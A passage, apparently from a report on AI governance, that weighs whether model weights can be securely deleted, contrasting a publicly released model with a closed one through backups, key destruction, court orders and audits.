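| No readable copies | Fails, because strangers have the file | Possible, if nobody has stolen or mislaid one |
| No traces on devices | Fails for devices the developer can't reach | Possible, with purged or destroyed drives |
| No keys to encrypted copies | Irrelevant, because the file is public | Possible, if every backup of the keys is gone |
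| No checkpoints | Possible | Possible |
| No close descendants | Fails, because K3.1 Pro and other versions are public | Uncertain, because outsiders don't know which later models came from it |
| A missing part of the recipe | Probably met already | Probably met already |

Moonshot AI could delete its own K3 files, and Hugging Face and other hosts could take down their pages. That might keep new users away, but the weights would survive on any disk whose owner had kept them. A court could order the known owners to delete their copies, but it couldn't identify the rest, so the order would achieve none of the three grades even if Moonshot complied fully. K3's recipe probably can't be repeated exactly, but that makes no difference while a copy exists.

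Anthropic could come much closer to secure deletion with Sonnet 3.6. The company and any cloud provider that had served the model would have to delete the weights, the checkpoints and every rounded or fine-tuned version. Destroying the keys would make encrypted backups unreadable at once, but on a service with retention rules like Google Cloud's, their ciphertext and any unencrypted backups could take about six months to expire. Once all the backups were gone and Anthropic had purged the drives, the exact weights would probably be information-theoretically irrecoverable, because it is unlikely that anyone could repeat the training bit for bit.

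Sonnet 3.6's behaviour would be harder to remove than its weights. Users have saved conversations with the model, and anyone could use them to train another model to imitate it. If Anthropic built a later model from Sonnet 3.6's weights, the court would have to decide whether to order that model destroyed too.

Anthropic could swear that it had done all this, and an auditor could inspect the records of the company and its cloud partners. Neither step could rule out that an intruder had copied the weights years earlier without leaving a trace in the logs.
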